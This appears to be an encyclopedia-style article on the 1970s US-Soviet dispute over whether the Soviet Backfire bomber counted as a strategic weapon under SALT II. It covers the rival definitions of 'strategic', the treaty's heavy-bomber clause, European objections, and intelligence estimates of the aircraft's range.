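# The Backfire Bomber Dispute: Deciding Whether a Dual-Role System Counts as Strategic

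## The SALT limits and the bomber left outside them

The Backfire bomber dispute was a disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, from 1974 to 1979, over whether a new Soviet aircraft, the Tupolev Tu-22M, should count under the limits of the SALT II arms treaty. Backfire was NATO's code name for the aircraft. SALT II limited strategic weapons, roughly the long-range nuclear forces with which each superpower could strike the other's homeland. The Backfire's main targets were in Europe and at sea, but US analysts calculated that under some conditions it could also reach the United States. This made it a dual-role system, able to do both a task that the treaty limited and one that it did not, without any change that outsiders could reliably see. The two governments eventually left it out of the limits, and the Soviet Union gave a written statement about it instead.

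### Why the talks limited launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened in November 1969. The first round ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972 with a treaty on missile defenses and an Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and for ballistic missiles on submarines. A launcher is the underground silo or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, the nuclear explosives that the missiles carried.

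Part of the reason was that neither government would admit inspectors, so the negotiators looked for limits that each side could check from outside the other's territory. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, both 1972 documents rely on "national technical means of verification," meaning satellites and other remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment against them. This favored limits on large objects that stay outdoors. The early American CORONA satellites, according to The Space Review, could pick out buildings, submarines and aircraft but gave little technical detail about many of them.

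A silo is easy to find in a satellite photograph, but the photograph does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. By 1970 engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. These are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a paper for the US Congress on the next round of talks, described the choice to limit launchers as partly a reflection of what each side could and could not monitor. Once a missile is in its launcher, only a physical inspection can establish how many warheads it has. The American Minuteman III, for example, had flown in tests with seven, and a Soviet satellite could not have confirmed the US statement that it was deployed with three.

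SALT II later dealt with this through counting rules, which set what counts toward a limit and by how much. If a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it actually carried. The rule overcounted, but both sides could apply it using tests they had observed.

Monitoring was only part of the explanation, because the United States also led in MIRVs and wanted to keep its lead. In *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study written at the State Department in 1979–80, US Air Force colonel Croker records that at the first SALT session the Americans sought freedom to develop MIRVs while the Soviets wanted a ban. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, treats the higher Soviet launcher total of 1972 (about 2,350 missile launchers, against 1,710 for the United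 States) as compensation for American advantages in warheads and accuracy.

The 1972 agreement did not limit bombers. When the two governments were preparing for talks in 1968, they had agreed to leave them out. The Soviets wanted to avoid the related subject of air defenses. The Americans, Croker writes, saw how hard it would be to separate strategic aircraft from tactical ones, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought bomber limits irrelevant because both bomber forces were already shrinking. During SALT I, the United States proposed a freeze on bombers, but the Soviet Union replied that any such limit must also cover American forward-based systems, the nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe and Asia and on carriers that could reach Soviet territory. The two sides postponed the question to the next round.

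### The Vladivostok ceilings

The SALT II talks began in November 1972 and made little headway for two years. On 23 and 24 November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and settled the framework of a treaty to run through 1985. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, the agreed record that the Americans handed to the Soviet ambassador on 10 December, sets out the terms. Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, an aggregate of ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers. Each could choose its own mix, except that neither could build new land-based ICBM launchers. No more than 1,320 of the missiles could have MIRVs. If a bomber carried air-to-surface missiles with a range above 600 kilometers, each missile would count as one delivery vehicle.

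The Soviet Union stopped insisting that the forward-based systems count. Bombers now fell under a SALT ceiling for the first time, so the classification of a single aircraft type could affect how many other weapons a side could keep. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1974), in *SALT Fact Sheet*, put existing Soviet forces at about 2,500 delivery vehicles and American forces at about 2,300. The Soviet Union therefore had to give up about 100 to reach the ceiling, while the United States was already below it. Each Backfire that counted would have required the Soviet Union to give up one more missile launcher or bomber. By the summer of 1979 it had built 131 Backfires, so counting them all would have more than doubled the reduction that Vladivostok required.

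Yet the agreed record refers to "heavy bombers" without defining them or naming any. The two leaders' public statement, as reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*, is even vaguer, mentioning only "a certain agreed aggregate number" of strategic delivery vehicles.

American officials drew opposite conclusions from this. Straight after the summit, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told reporters, according to Croker, that neither the Backfire nor the FB-111, a smaller American bomber, would count as a heavy bomber. But the Soviet draft of the record said "heavy bombers" where Soviet negotiators used to say "strategic bombers", and Lodal, a member of Kissinger's staff, soon advised him in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the new wording helped the American case. Under that wording, the Backfire could count as a heavy bomber even if its role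 was not strategic, and the FB-111 could be excluded as a medium bomber despite its strategic role. This was clever drafting, but it did not amount to a shared understanding, and the treaty's eventual definition, which listed types of aircraft, was more than four years away.

The treaty that the two sides signed on 18 June 1979 initially kept the Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400, according to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the negotiations. It would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250 at the end of 1981, but the United States never ratified the treaty.

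### The aircraft

The Tupolev design bureau developed the Tu-22M in the 1960s. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* describes it as an entirely new aircraft whose makers kept the number of the Tu-22, an earlier and disappointing medium bomber, to win political approval at home. The Tu-22M had two missions, medium-range bombing and attacks on American aircraft carriers.

Croker's table, which draws on the aviation press of the 1970s, shows what Western readers believed about the Backfire during the dispute. The bomber was 133 feet long, with a crew of three and two large turbofan engines related to those of the Tu-144, the Soviet supersonic airliner. Its wings could pivot in flight, from a span of 113 feet for takeoff and fuel-efficient cruising to 86 feet for flying at more than twice the speed of sound at high altitude. It weighed 270,000 pounds (about 122 tonnes) fully loaded,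 more than twice as much as the FB-111 and nearly two-thirds as much as the B-1, the heavy bomber the United States was then developing. It could carry nuclear bombs, conventional bombs on external racks, or air-to-surface missiles, and it had a cannon in the tail.

The Backfire's size put it between the accepted categories. Early Backfires also had a refueling probe, a fixed pipe at the nose for taking fuel from a tanker aircraft in flight. The probe made longer missions possible in principle, but the Soviet Union had few tankers that could have supported them.

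American knowledge of the program came largely from satellites. The CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983), a secret count by government photo-interpreters, dates the first sighting to August 1969, at an aircraft factory in Kazan. The prototype model, Backfire A, had large pods on its wings. The Soviet Union built only seven Backfire As, and the interpreters never saw one at an operational base. Backfire B, with wider wings and no pods, appeared at Kazan in November 1971 and became the first model in series production.

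Long Range Aviation, the Soviet air force's bomber arm, received its first operational Backfires at Poltava in July 1974, and Naval Aviation received its first at Oktyabrskoye that November. The split between the two services remained even. In July 1979 the interpreters found 49 Backfire Bs at the bases of each service. Most of the other 33 aircraft were at the factory or at flight test centers.

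These figures show how well national technical means suited the task of counting the bombers. Each bomber had to leave the factory and stand on an airfield, so interpreters could cover the whole program by looking at thirteen sites each summer. But photographs of a parked airplane could not establish how far it could fly with a given load, let alone where the Soviet Union would send it in a war.

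### Range and combat radius

Much of the argument depended on two easily confused measures of distance. Range is the total distance an aircraft can fly on one load of fuel. Combat radius is how far it can fly and still return to its base.

Suppose a bomber's range, the distance it can fly without refueling, is 4,000 nautical miles (about 7,400 kilometers). Its combat radius, the farthest it can go and still return to base, is at most 2,000 miles, and somewhat less after allowing for a fuel reserve and maneuvering near the target. A city 3,000 miles from the base is outside the radius but within range. The bomber can attack it, but the crew must then land in another country, refuel from a tanker, or be lost.

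Croker gives the Backfire an unrefueled combat radius of over 2,500 nautical miles and, from a preliminary US analysis, a maximum range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles. The two figures describe much the same performance, but officials who looked at the radius saw an aircraft for use around the edges of the Soviet Union, while those who looked at the range saw a possible one-way attack on the United States.

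Both figures are for flight at high altitude and below the speed of sound, which uses the least fuel. A bomber that flies low to avoid radar, or accelerates past the speed of sound, covers much less ground. Range also depends on load. On the weights in Croker's table, an otherwise empty Backfire with full fuel tanks would have been only about 5,100 pounds under its maximum takeoff weight. Its maximum payload was 22,075 pounds, so it could not take off with full loads of both fuel and weapons. Analysts had to assume a load and a flight path before they could estimate the range, and US agencies' estimates came to differ by more than a thousand nautical miles.

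### The people and the course of the dispute

Gerald Ford, president from August 1974 to January 1977, agreed to the ceilings but failed to turn them into a treaty. His successor, Jimmy Carter, at first wanted lower ceilings, then signed SALT II in 1979. Leonid Brezhnev, general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, personally assured both administrations that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber and treated the matter as one of honor. Henry Kissinger led the American side of the talks under Ford, and Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, took over in 1977. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, negotiated with both.

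The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the armed services, consistently recommended counting the Backfire under the SALT limits. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no say in policy, but it estimated a shorter range for the bomber than military intelligence did, which weakened the Chiefs' case. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favored strong defense budgets, also wanted the Backfire counted. He had influence because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The State Department's *Preface* to its volume of SALT II documents calls him "a constant thorn in the side" of the White House.

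The main events ran as follows:

- August 1969: a US satellite photographs the first Backfire at Kazan.
- 1973: a Pentagon delegate tries to raise the Backfire in the talks, and Kissinger has the delegation drop it.
- July 1974: the first operational Backfires reach Long Range Aviation.
- November 1974: Ford and Brezhnev agree on 2,400 delivery vehicles at Vladivostok.
- February–March 1975: a Soviet draft treaty leaves the Backfire out, and the American draft counts it.
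- January–February 1976: Kissinger's compromises fail, and Ford gives up on a treaty that year.
- March 1977: Vance takes Carter's first proposals to Moscow, and the Soviets reject them.
- September 1977: Gromyko offers a letter of assurances about the aircraft.
- June 1979: Brezhnev hands over a statement on the Backfire, and the two leaders sign SALT II.

By the end of the 1970s, satellites had left little doubt about how many Backfires the Soviet Union had or where it kept them. The two governments disagreed about whether the bomber was strategic. To settle that, they needed a test for what counts as a strategic system, and the Vladivostok record did not contain one.

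## What made a weapon strategic

The two governments brought different definitions of a strategic weapon to the first SALT session in November 1969. Soviet negotiators, Croker writes, called a weapon strategic if it could attack the other party's homeland. The Americans reserved the word for weapons of intercontinental range, which could reach one superpower's territory from the other's. A missile in a silo in Siberia or North Dakota was strategic under both definitions. Weapons kept abroad, close to the opponent, such as the American forward-based systems, were strategic only under the Soviet definition. The Soviet Union had no comparable force near American shores.

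### The two definitions

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington research institute, feared that the Carter administration was playing down the Backfire. Its 1978 paper *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* points out that the Soviet test ignored where a weapon was launched from. A fighter-bomber based in West Germany or on a carrier in the Mediterranean counted as strategic if it could carry a nuclear bomb to Soviet soil, even if it could not cross the Atlantic. A Soviet medium-range missile aimed at Hamburg did not count, because it could not reach the United States. The test would have included American forward-based systems in the total and left out the Soviet weapons they faced.

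According to Heritage, American officials answered that these aircraft offset the larger Soviet-bloc forces in Europe, and that limiting them without Soviet cuts would be destabilizing and cause trouble within NATO. This argument concerned the aircraft's purpose, but Soviet planners had to consider their capabilities. In December 1970, Kissinger chaired a meeting of the Verification Panel, the White House committee that prepared American positions for the talks. "Their point is not a frivolous one," he said, according to the minutes in the CIA's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970), and he asked the others to suppose that the United States sent 200 F-111s to Europe. These long-range fighter-bombers would have greatly increased the forces able to strike Soviet territory without changing the number of ICBMs, submarine missiles or heavy bombers.

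The panel could not agree on a name for such weapons. Kissinger suggested "non-limited nuclear systems", but noticed that a system would no longer fit the name once the two sides agreed to limit it. The Joint Chiefs preferred "nuclear-capable". David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, thought that too broad, since perhaps only 100 of the several hundred aircraft that could carry nuclear or conventional bombs had a dedicated nuclear role. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Chiefs, replied that an aircraft could switch roles "in about an hour". Counting aircraft by capability rather than assignment therefore gave a total several times larger. Moorer wanted to refuse to discuss the subject. He warned that if the United States wavered, it would end up arguing with the Russians about every carrier it sent into the Mediterranean.

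Each definition suited the geography of the country that proposed it. Atomic Archive notes that the United States had promised to defend allies overseas, in Western Europe and Japan, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbors. American forces protecting allies were therefore often within reach of Soviet territory, but Soviet forces protecting allies were far from the United States. A count based on intercontinental range did not limit this American advantage.

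Nazarkin (2021), an account by a former Soviet arms negotiator, gives the same reason for a later refusal. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, the Americans proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles and keeping heavy bombers. The Soviet Union could not accept because its location and lack of air bases near the United States put it at a disadvantage in bombers.

At Vladivostok the Soviet Union dropped its demand to count the forward-based systems, but it did not give up the definition. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, an American working copy of the draft treaty from November 1975, records a Soviet proposal from that summer that the United States promise to reduce the nuclear systems whose "geographical deployment" let them reach Soviet territory. Soviet negotiators also said they would raise forward-based systems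 again in the next round of talks.

### The same aircraft under both tests

The Soviet Union kept its Backfires at home, so under both definitions the aircraft was strategic if it could reach the United States from Soviet bases. Neither definition settled whether the crew also had to be able to return, and the American case for calling the Backfire strategic relied on one-way flights.

At a National Security Council meeting in September 1975, Kissinger agreed that the Backfire could reach the United States on a one-way mission, but said that counting such missions would oblige the United States to consider its own forward-based systems. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* record his example of a recent stop at Mildenhall, an air base in eastern England, where the commander boasted that all his planes could reach Moscow. General George Brown,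 by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he had brought a map of where the planes were assigned to go. Kissinger replied that the commander had been speaking of their capability.

Requiring a return flight would have helped the Soviet case, though less than it might seem. Croker mentions reports of Backfire reconnaissance flights from Anadyr, on the Bering Sea. With a combat radius of 2,500 nautical miles, a bomber could fly from there to Alaska and back with plenty of fuel left. Taken literally, the Soviet definition therefore covered the Backfire. Brezhnev based his defense on distance. A briefing paper at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes him presenting official performance data, including a maximum operational range, to support the Soviet position that the Backfire did not belong in SALT.

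The United States also had a borderline bomber, the FB-111, a version of the F-111 adapted for strategic bombing. It had about 75 of them. The FB-111 could attack the Soviet Union with tanker support, but without refueling it was a medium bomber. American officials had good reason to prefer unrefueled range as the measure. Croker reports that the first Backfire estimates given to the delegation covered only unrefueled flight, because American strategic aircraft depended heavily on refueling and Washington wanted to keep its tanker fleet out of the talks.

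The table applies each test to the main aircraft in the argument, and adds the result in the signed treaty.

| Aircraft | Able to strike the other superpower's homeland (Soviet test) | Intercontinental range (American test) | Named as a heavy bomber in SALT II |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-52 (US), Bear (USSR) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backfire (USSR) | On one-way flights, and to Alaska and back | Marginally, on one-way flights | No |
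| FB-111 (US) | Yes, with tankers | Only with tankers | No |
| F-111 and other fighter-bombers in Europe (US) | Yes | No | No |

The Heritage paper reports a widespread belief that the Ford administration was ready in 1975 to exempt the Backfire if the Soviet Union stopped asking to count the FB-111 and other American tactical aircraft. Heritage disliked the bargain, citing General Brown's view that the Backfire's capabilities were "similar or superior" to those of aircraft that both sides accepted as heavy bombers.

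In Croker's summary, the State Department answered that the Backfire was no more effective than the more numerous American aircraft in Europe, so the United States would lose more than it gained by reopening the subject. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, gave senators a similar explanation in 1979, saying that a series of compromises had removed both the Backfire and the American nuclear weapons in Europe from the treaty, according to The Washington Post's *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*. On this account, the Backfire was excluded as part of a bargain, which does not show that either side had accepted the other's definition.

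### Why the negotiators stopped defining "heavy bomber"

American delegates failed to find an acceptable definition of "heavy bomber" during SALT I and tried again in early 1975. Congress had criticized the 1972 agreement, and a working group under General Edward Rowny, the Joint Chiefs' representative on the delegation, set out to define every weapon that the new treaty would limit. By May the argument had become so bitter that the head of the delegation, Ambassador U. Alexis Johnson, ordered an end to attempts to define "heavy bomber."

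By then everyone involved could see how any wording would affect the Backfire, so no neutral definition was available. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, had already spent seven hours at the Pentagon questioning Rowny and a group of experts on whether the aircraft was a heavy bomber, and they still held that it was. But Johnson considered counting it within the 2,400 ceiling "clearly nonnegotiable" because of the extra cuts the Soviets would have to make. He told Croker that insisting on the Backfire would frustrate the Vladivostok agreement, and that there were better ways to do that if that was the aim. A definition that excluded the bomber, however, would have given up the Pentagon's case.

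The two sides kept exchanging lists of heavy bombers. In the November 1975 draft, the American text lists the Soviet heavy bombers as the Bear, the Bison (an older four-engine jet) and the Backfire, while the Soviet text lists only the Bear and the Bison. The Americans proposed including future aircraft with "capabilities" similar or superior to those of the listed bombers, but the Soviets wanted the word "characteristics". Capabilities include any mission an aircraft can fly, such as a one-way flight at the limit of its fuel, whereas characteristics might mean only its size, weight and design. The American wording would therefore have made it easier to count another bomber like the Backfire.

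American notes on the same draft describe a proposed change that would have let each country list any of its own aircraft types as heavy bombers, even those that were not bombers in the ordinary sense. The draft allowed ballistic missiles only on heavy bombers, and the change was meant to let the United States put them on aircraft such as the C-5A, a military cargo plane.

### Article II of the treaty

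The signed treaty defines missiles and bombers differently. In the American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a land-based launcher counts if its missile can fly more than 5,500 kilometers, the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union. That figure depends on the choice to measure between those two borders, since Alaska and Siberia are less than 100 kilometers apart.

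Article II, paragraph 3, gives no range for bombers. It counts four groups as heavy bombers:

- for the United States, the B-52 and B-1 types, and for the Soviet Union, the Tupolev-95 (Bear) and Myasishchev (Bison) types;
- in the future, types that can carry out a heavy bomber's mission in a manner "similar or superior" to those named;
- types equipped for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometers;
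- types equipped for air-to-surface ballistic missiles, which the treaty defines as having a range of more than 600 kilometers.

A single range figure works fairly well for missiles. A ballistic missile makes one flight, without refueling or returning, and the other side can observe its tests. A bomber has no single range. Negotiators could have set standard conditions for measuring one, as they did for cruise missiles. The agreed statements in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) define a cruise missile's range as the farthest it can fly in its standard design mode before its fuel runs out. A similar rule for bombers would easily have counted the Backfire as strategic on the preliminary American estimate of its range, which was above 8,800 kilometers. The Soviet Union would have been very unlikely to agree to such a rule.

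Under a higher range threshold, whether the Backfire counted as strategic would have depended on whose estimate of its range the parties used. Heritage says a heavy bomber is commonly understood to have an unrefueled range of about 6,000 kilometers, and it puts recent American estimates for the Backfire at 3,500 to 6,000 miles, or roughly 5,600 to 9,700 kilometers.

With a list of aircraft types, an analyst only needs to recognize the airplane. Every B-52 counts, whatever its base or its load that day. The parties also did not have to agree on why a type was included, so they could sign even if American officials still believed that the Backfire had intercontinental range and Soviet officials still denied it.

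But the list followed no consistent principle. It included the B-1, whose production Carter had canceled, and left out the Backfire, which the Soviet Union was still building. It also included the Bison. *Reckless Concession*, an American press column from George Bush's time as CIA director, had called the Bison "less competent" than the Backfire and argued that the Backfire should therefore count too.

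The clause on future types brought back the question that Johnson's delegation had dropped. It refers to the "mission of a heavy bomber", which the treaty does not define, rather than to "capabilities" or "characteristics". An agreed statement left the criteria to the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled questions about carrying out the SALT agreements. The clause also fit the Backfire poorly, because the aircraft was not on the list of current heavy bombers and, after five years in service, was not a future type.

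Under the cruise missile clause, an aircraft's status depends on its weapons. A long-range missile makes up for a bomber's shorter range because the crew can release it far from the target. The Backfire's own missiles, the AS-4 and AS-6, had an operational range of about 150 nautical miles (280 kilometers), according to Heritage, although their maximum range was reportedly much greater. The operational range was well below the 600-kilometer threshold. If the Soviet Union had refitted a Backfire to carry longer-range cruise missiles, Article VI would have brought it under the limits as soon as it left the workshop. It would have counted toward both the aggregate limit and the ceiling of 1,320 on missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

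The drafters also had to prevent other kinds of aircraft from being used as heavy bombers. An agreed statement defines bombers as airplanes of types "initially constructed to be equipped for bombs or missiles", which excludes transports and airliners. Article VIII forbids converting such aircraft to perform a heavy bomber's mission. Separate provisions exempted some aircraft that looked like heavy bombers but could not perform that mission.

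### The European objection

Under both definitions, only the homelands of the two superpowers mattered. This left out Western Europe, all of which the Backfire could reach. Croker describes it as the only Soviet aircraft that could fly at high subsonic speed and low altitude from the western Soviet Union to any target in NATO Europe and return. For people in cities it could destroy, such as Hamburg or Rotterdam, the Backfire was strategic whether or not it could also reach the United States.

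Helmut Schmidt (1977), the West German chancellor, described the wider European worry in his Alastair Buchan Memorial Lecture in London on 28 October 1977. He argued that SALT was making the two superpowers' strategic forces equal, so that they neutralized each other. This gave more weight to the forces in Europe, where he saw the Soviet side as stronger in both conventional and shorter-range nuclear arms. He concluded that an agreement confined to the superpowers would weaken Western Europe's security unless negotiators removed the European imbalance at the same time.

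The argument depends on how NATO expected to deter a Soviet attack. The United States might respond to an attack on West Germany with its strategic forces, and for years its lead in those forces had made the threat more believable. Once the two sides were equal, an American president would have more reason to hesitate, and weapons suited to a war in Europe would matter more. The Backfire was one of these weapons, and the proposed treaty would leave it out of the aggregate. An American negotiator who wanted a limit on ICBMs would see this as a reasonable concession, but a West German could see the treaty as limiting the weapons aimed at America and not those aimed at Germany.

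A definition based on this view would have counted the Backfire whether or not it could reach the United States. It would also have greatly expanded the talks. If the ability to destroy a European city made a weapon strategic, American fighter-bombers in Europe would qualify because they could destroy Warsaw or Minsk, and so would the shorter-range missiles on both sides. The allies would also have had a strong claim to take part. American officials preferred to leave such weapons to other talks. Schlesinger told the National Security Council in 1975 that the forward-based systems were "alliance oriented" and belonged in the separate negotiations on forces in Europe, and Croker expected that the Backfire, too, would come up next as a theater weapon.

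American reassurances calmed the allies for a time. David Owen, the British foreign secretary, said that Britain had no criticism of how the United States had consulted Europe on SALT, but the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* reports that the worries returned during 1978. The allies had reason to worry about the Soviet definition. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* describes a Soviet proposal from the mid-1980s that still defined a strategic weapon as any nuclear system able to strike the other side's territory. The proposal would have counted American missiles in Europe and attack aircraft on carriers, but not more than 300 Backfires that could easily strike NATO's European members.

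## How far the Backfire could fly

Under both definitions, the Backfire's status depended on how far it could fly, and American analysts had to work that out without examining the aircraft. In their joint estimate of December 1976, the CIA and the State Department put the maximum range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles (about 6,500 to 7,700 kilometers), while the Air Force put it at 5,400 (10,000 kilometers). The true figure, which became known after the Cold War, was about 3,700 nautical miles, according to The Space Review. The agencies disagreed largely because they made different assumptions about things satellites could not photograph, such as how much of the airplane was fuel tank.

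### From photographs to a range

The analysts began by measuring the airframe. By the mid-1970s the GAMBIT reconnaissance satellites could pick out details smaller than 30 centimeters, and interpreters could check their measurements against aircraft of known size on the same airfield, such as the Bear. They also used physical models. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Three-Dimensional Model Announcement* describes a 15-pound model of the Backfire B that the center prepared for its imagery analysts.

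Analysts estimated the room for fuel from the airplane's outside dimensions, subtracting the space taken up by the engines, their long air ducts, the cockpit, the weapons bay and the wheel wells. Jet fuel weighs about 0.8 tonnes per cubic meter, so the 68 tonnes listed in Croker's table would fill 85 cubic meters. A 1992 Tupolev fact sheet gives the fuel load as 54 tonnes, which would fill about 68 cubic meters. The difference of 17 cubic meters is roughly the load space of a large delivery van, and analysts could easily misjudge that much inside a 40-meter airplane they had seen only from outside.

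They then had to assume how much fuel the engines burned and how much drag the airframe produced. Western observers had seen the Tu-144 airliner at the 1973 Paris Air Show, but nobody in the West knew how much the bomber's engines differed from the airliner's. Telemetry, the measurements a test aircraft radios to the ground, would have helped. The Space Review cites one source who said the CIA had some from Backfire test flights.

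The last choice was the flight profile, the height and speed at each stage of the mission. The Heritage Foundation reprinted a table from a 1975 issue of *International Defense Review* that gives the Backfire a combat radius of 6,000 kilometers if it stays high throughout. The table's figure drops almost 30 percent, to 4,250 kilometers, if the bomber descends to low altitude near the target.

### The Breguet equation

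Engineers combine these quantities in the Breguet range equation, named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet. For a jet flying at a steady speed, it is:

R = (V / c) × (L / D) × ln(W₀ / W₁)

- R is the range.
- V is the speed.
- c is the specific fuel consumption, the weight of fuel that the engines burn each hour for each unit of thrust.
- L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, which measures how efficiently the airframe flies.
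- W₀ is the aircraft's weight at the start, and W₁ is its weight when the fuel is gone.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The logarithm appears because the aircraft gets lighter as it flies. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so an airplane that weighs 100 tonnes and has a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 needs 10 tonnes of thrust. If c is 0.64, it burns 6.4 tonnes of fuel an hour. At 50 tonnes it needs half the thrust and burns 3.2 tonnes an hour, so each tonne of fuel takes it twice as far. The logarithm adds up these changes between the starting weight and the final one.

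A Backfire that takes off at Croker's weight of 122.5 tonnes, including 68 tonnes of fuel, weighs 54.5 tonnes at the end of the flight. The ratio of the two weights is 2.25, and its logarithm is 0.81. If only 54 tonnes is fuel, the final weight is 68.5 tonnes, the ratio is 1.79 and the logarithm is 0.58. Nothing else in the equation changes, so the range falls by about 28 percent. A range of 5,400 nautical miles becomes about 3,875.

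This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the Air Force estimate, whose inputs may have been quite different. It also keeps the take-off weight fixed by replacing the missing fuel with 14 tonnes of structure or cargo. If the aircraft instead took off 14 tonnes lighter, the range would fall by only 15 percent, to about 4,600 miles. Still, the example shows that a mistake about the fuel tanks could by itself explain much of the disagreement.

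An error in engine efficiency could throw off the range estimate as much. The table that Heritage reprinted lists a specific fuel consumption of 0.64. With that figure, a cruising speed of 470 knots and 68 tonnes of fuel, the Backfire needs a lift-to-drag ratio of only about 9 to fly 5,400 miles. But the 0.64 was probably measured with the engine stationary on the ground, and turbofans generally burn more fuel for the same thrust in fast flight. If the true cruise figure were 0.8, the same airplane would fly about 4,300 miles.

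### Estimates before the CIA's revision

The earliest American figures were the highest. A 1970 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, put the Backfire's combat radius near 3,000 nautical miles, which implies a range of almost 6,000. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) reported one new analysis that supported that radius and another that put it lower, "perhaps much less." The report left the disagreement unresolved and stated that a confident estimate might have to wait until the bomber reached operational units.

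Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, disagreed in a footnote. He believed that detailed engineering studies had already confirmed the 1970 figure to within about 10 percent. By that figure, the Backfire had nearly twice the radius of the Badger, an older medium bomber, and about the same radius as the Bison heavy bomber. The estimate gave the Bison a radius of 3,050 nautical miles and a weight of 400,000 pounds. If Keegan was right, the Backfire could fly as far as a large subsonic bomber despite being two-thirds as heavy and shaped for supersonic flight. This was possible, since the Bison was a 1950s design, but the Backfire would have needed much more efficient engines.

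Several other studies seemed to support Keegan. The aircraft makers North American Rockwell and General Dynamics, Britain's Royal Air Force, and the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division all estimated long ranges. By 1976 most American intelligence agencies accepted a range of about 5,200 nautical miles.

### The CIA's new analysis

The CIA had begun to doubt these figures by April 1975. According to its own later chronology, other agencies already knew of its new analysis by then. The CIA commissioned two studies, one from an organization whose name is still secret and one from McDonnell Douglas, the maker of the F-15 fighter. The studies may not have been independent, because the McDonnell Douglas engineers may have started from data that another office had prepared.

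The new work drew on observed flights as well as the size of the airframe. This account comes from a hostile source, the report of an outside panel called Team B, which the CIA has since released. According to the report, the analysts studied twelve Backfire missions and concluded that the aircraft weighed about 236,000 pounds (107 tonnes), carried a payload of about 10,000 pounds, and had a radius of 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles. Doubling the radius gives a range of 3,700 to 4,200 nautical miles, close to the range the CIA defended at the end of 1976.

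These numbers also imply a smaller fuel load. If Croker's empty weight is right, a 236,000-pound Backfire with a 10,000-pound payload could carry about 111,000 pounds of fuel, or 50 tonnes. That is 18 tonnes less than in Croker's table and fairly close to the later Tupolev figure.

An article in The Space Review at one point gives a much lower CIA estimate of the range, 2,222 kilometers (1,200 nautical miles). That cannot be the maximum range, because the same article later gives the CIA's range as 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles. It looks more like a combat radius, though it is too short for the high-altitude flight that the CIA analyzed. It could also be the size of the reduction, since subtracting 1,200 from the earlier 5,200 leaves 4,000.

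### General Keegan's objections

In the summer of 1976, Keegan wrote to the CIA asking why every other study had produced a longer range. The CIA office in charge of the analysis replied that the earlier studies had all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines performed like an improved version of those on the supersonic airliner, and that the bomber took off and cruised with the best possible aerodynamics. Each assumption lengthened the estimated range, and none had been confirmed. This was a good answer, because agreement among studies that share unverified assumptions is weak evidence that the assumptions are right.

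Keegan also brought up the angle at which the aircraft lifted its nose on the runway, and whether it benefited from ground effect, the extra lift a wing gets close to the ground. More lift at take-off might let the aircraft carry more fuel. The CIA's analysts calculated that neither factor made much difference to its maximum range.

A more substantial argument was about whether the Backfire B's redesigned wings had increased its range. Keegan thought they had, and Croker also writes that the redesign improved performance. The CIA cited an unpublished NASA study which found that the larger wing added enough drag to cancel the benefit.

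The CIA's reply relied on new intelligence that remains partly secret. The reply's classification markings show that this intelligence included satellite photographs and intercepted communications. The reply also discussed the design of the landing gear, which mattered because the wheels fold into space that could otherwise hold fuel. Analysts could not have seen this design from above, so the CIA probably had pictures of a Backfire taking off or landing.

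Keegan was not persuaded, and in August he suggested two aerospace executives for an independent review. The CIA accepted his suggestion. That month, a Navy intelligence officer explaining the dispute to a superior called the evidence inconclusive and wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts."

### The split estimate and Team B

The agencies had not settled the matter by December 1976, so their annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces, NIE 11-3/8-76, gave both ranges. The CIA and the State Department judged that the Backfire had "marginal capabilities" against the United States without refueling. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and Air Force intelligence called those capabilities "significant". All of them agreed that refueling in the air would greatly extend the bomber's reach, even if the lowest estimate was correct.

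Team B challenged the CIA's position on different grounds. The Ford administration had set up the panel in May 1976 to review the evidence behind the national estimates and write a competing assessment. Its members compared the existing range figures rather than calculating their own, and observed that modest changes in the assumptions could raise the low figures or reduce the high ones.

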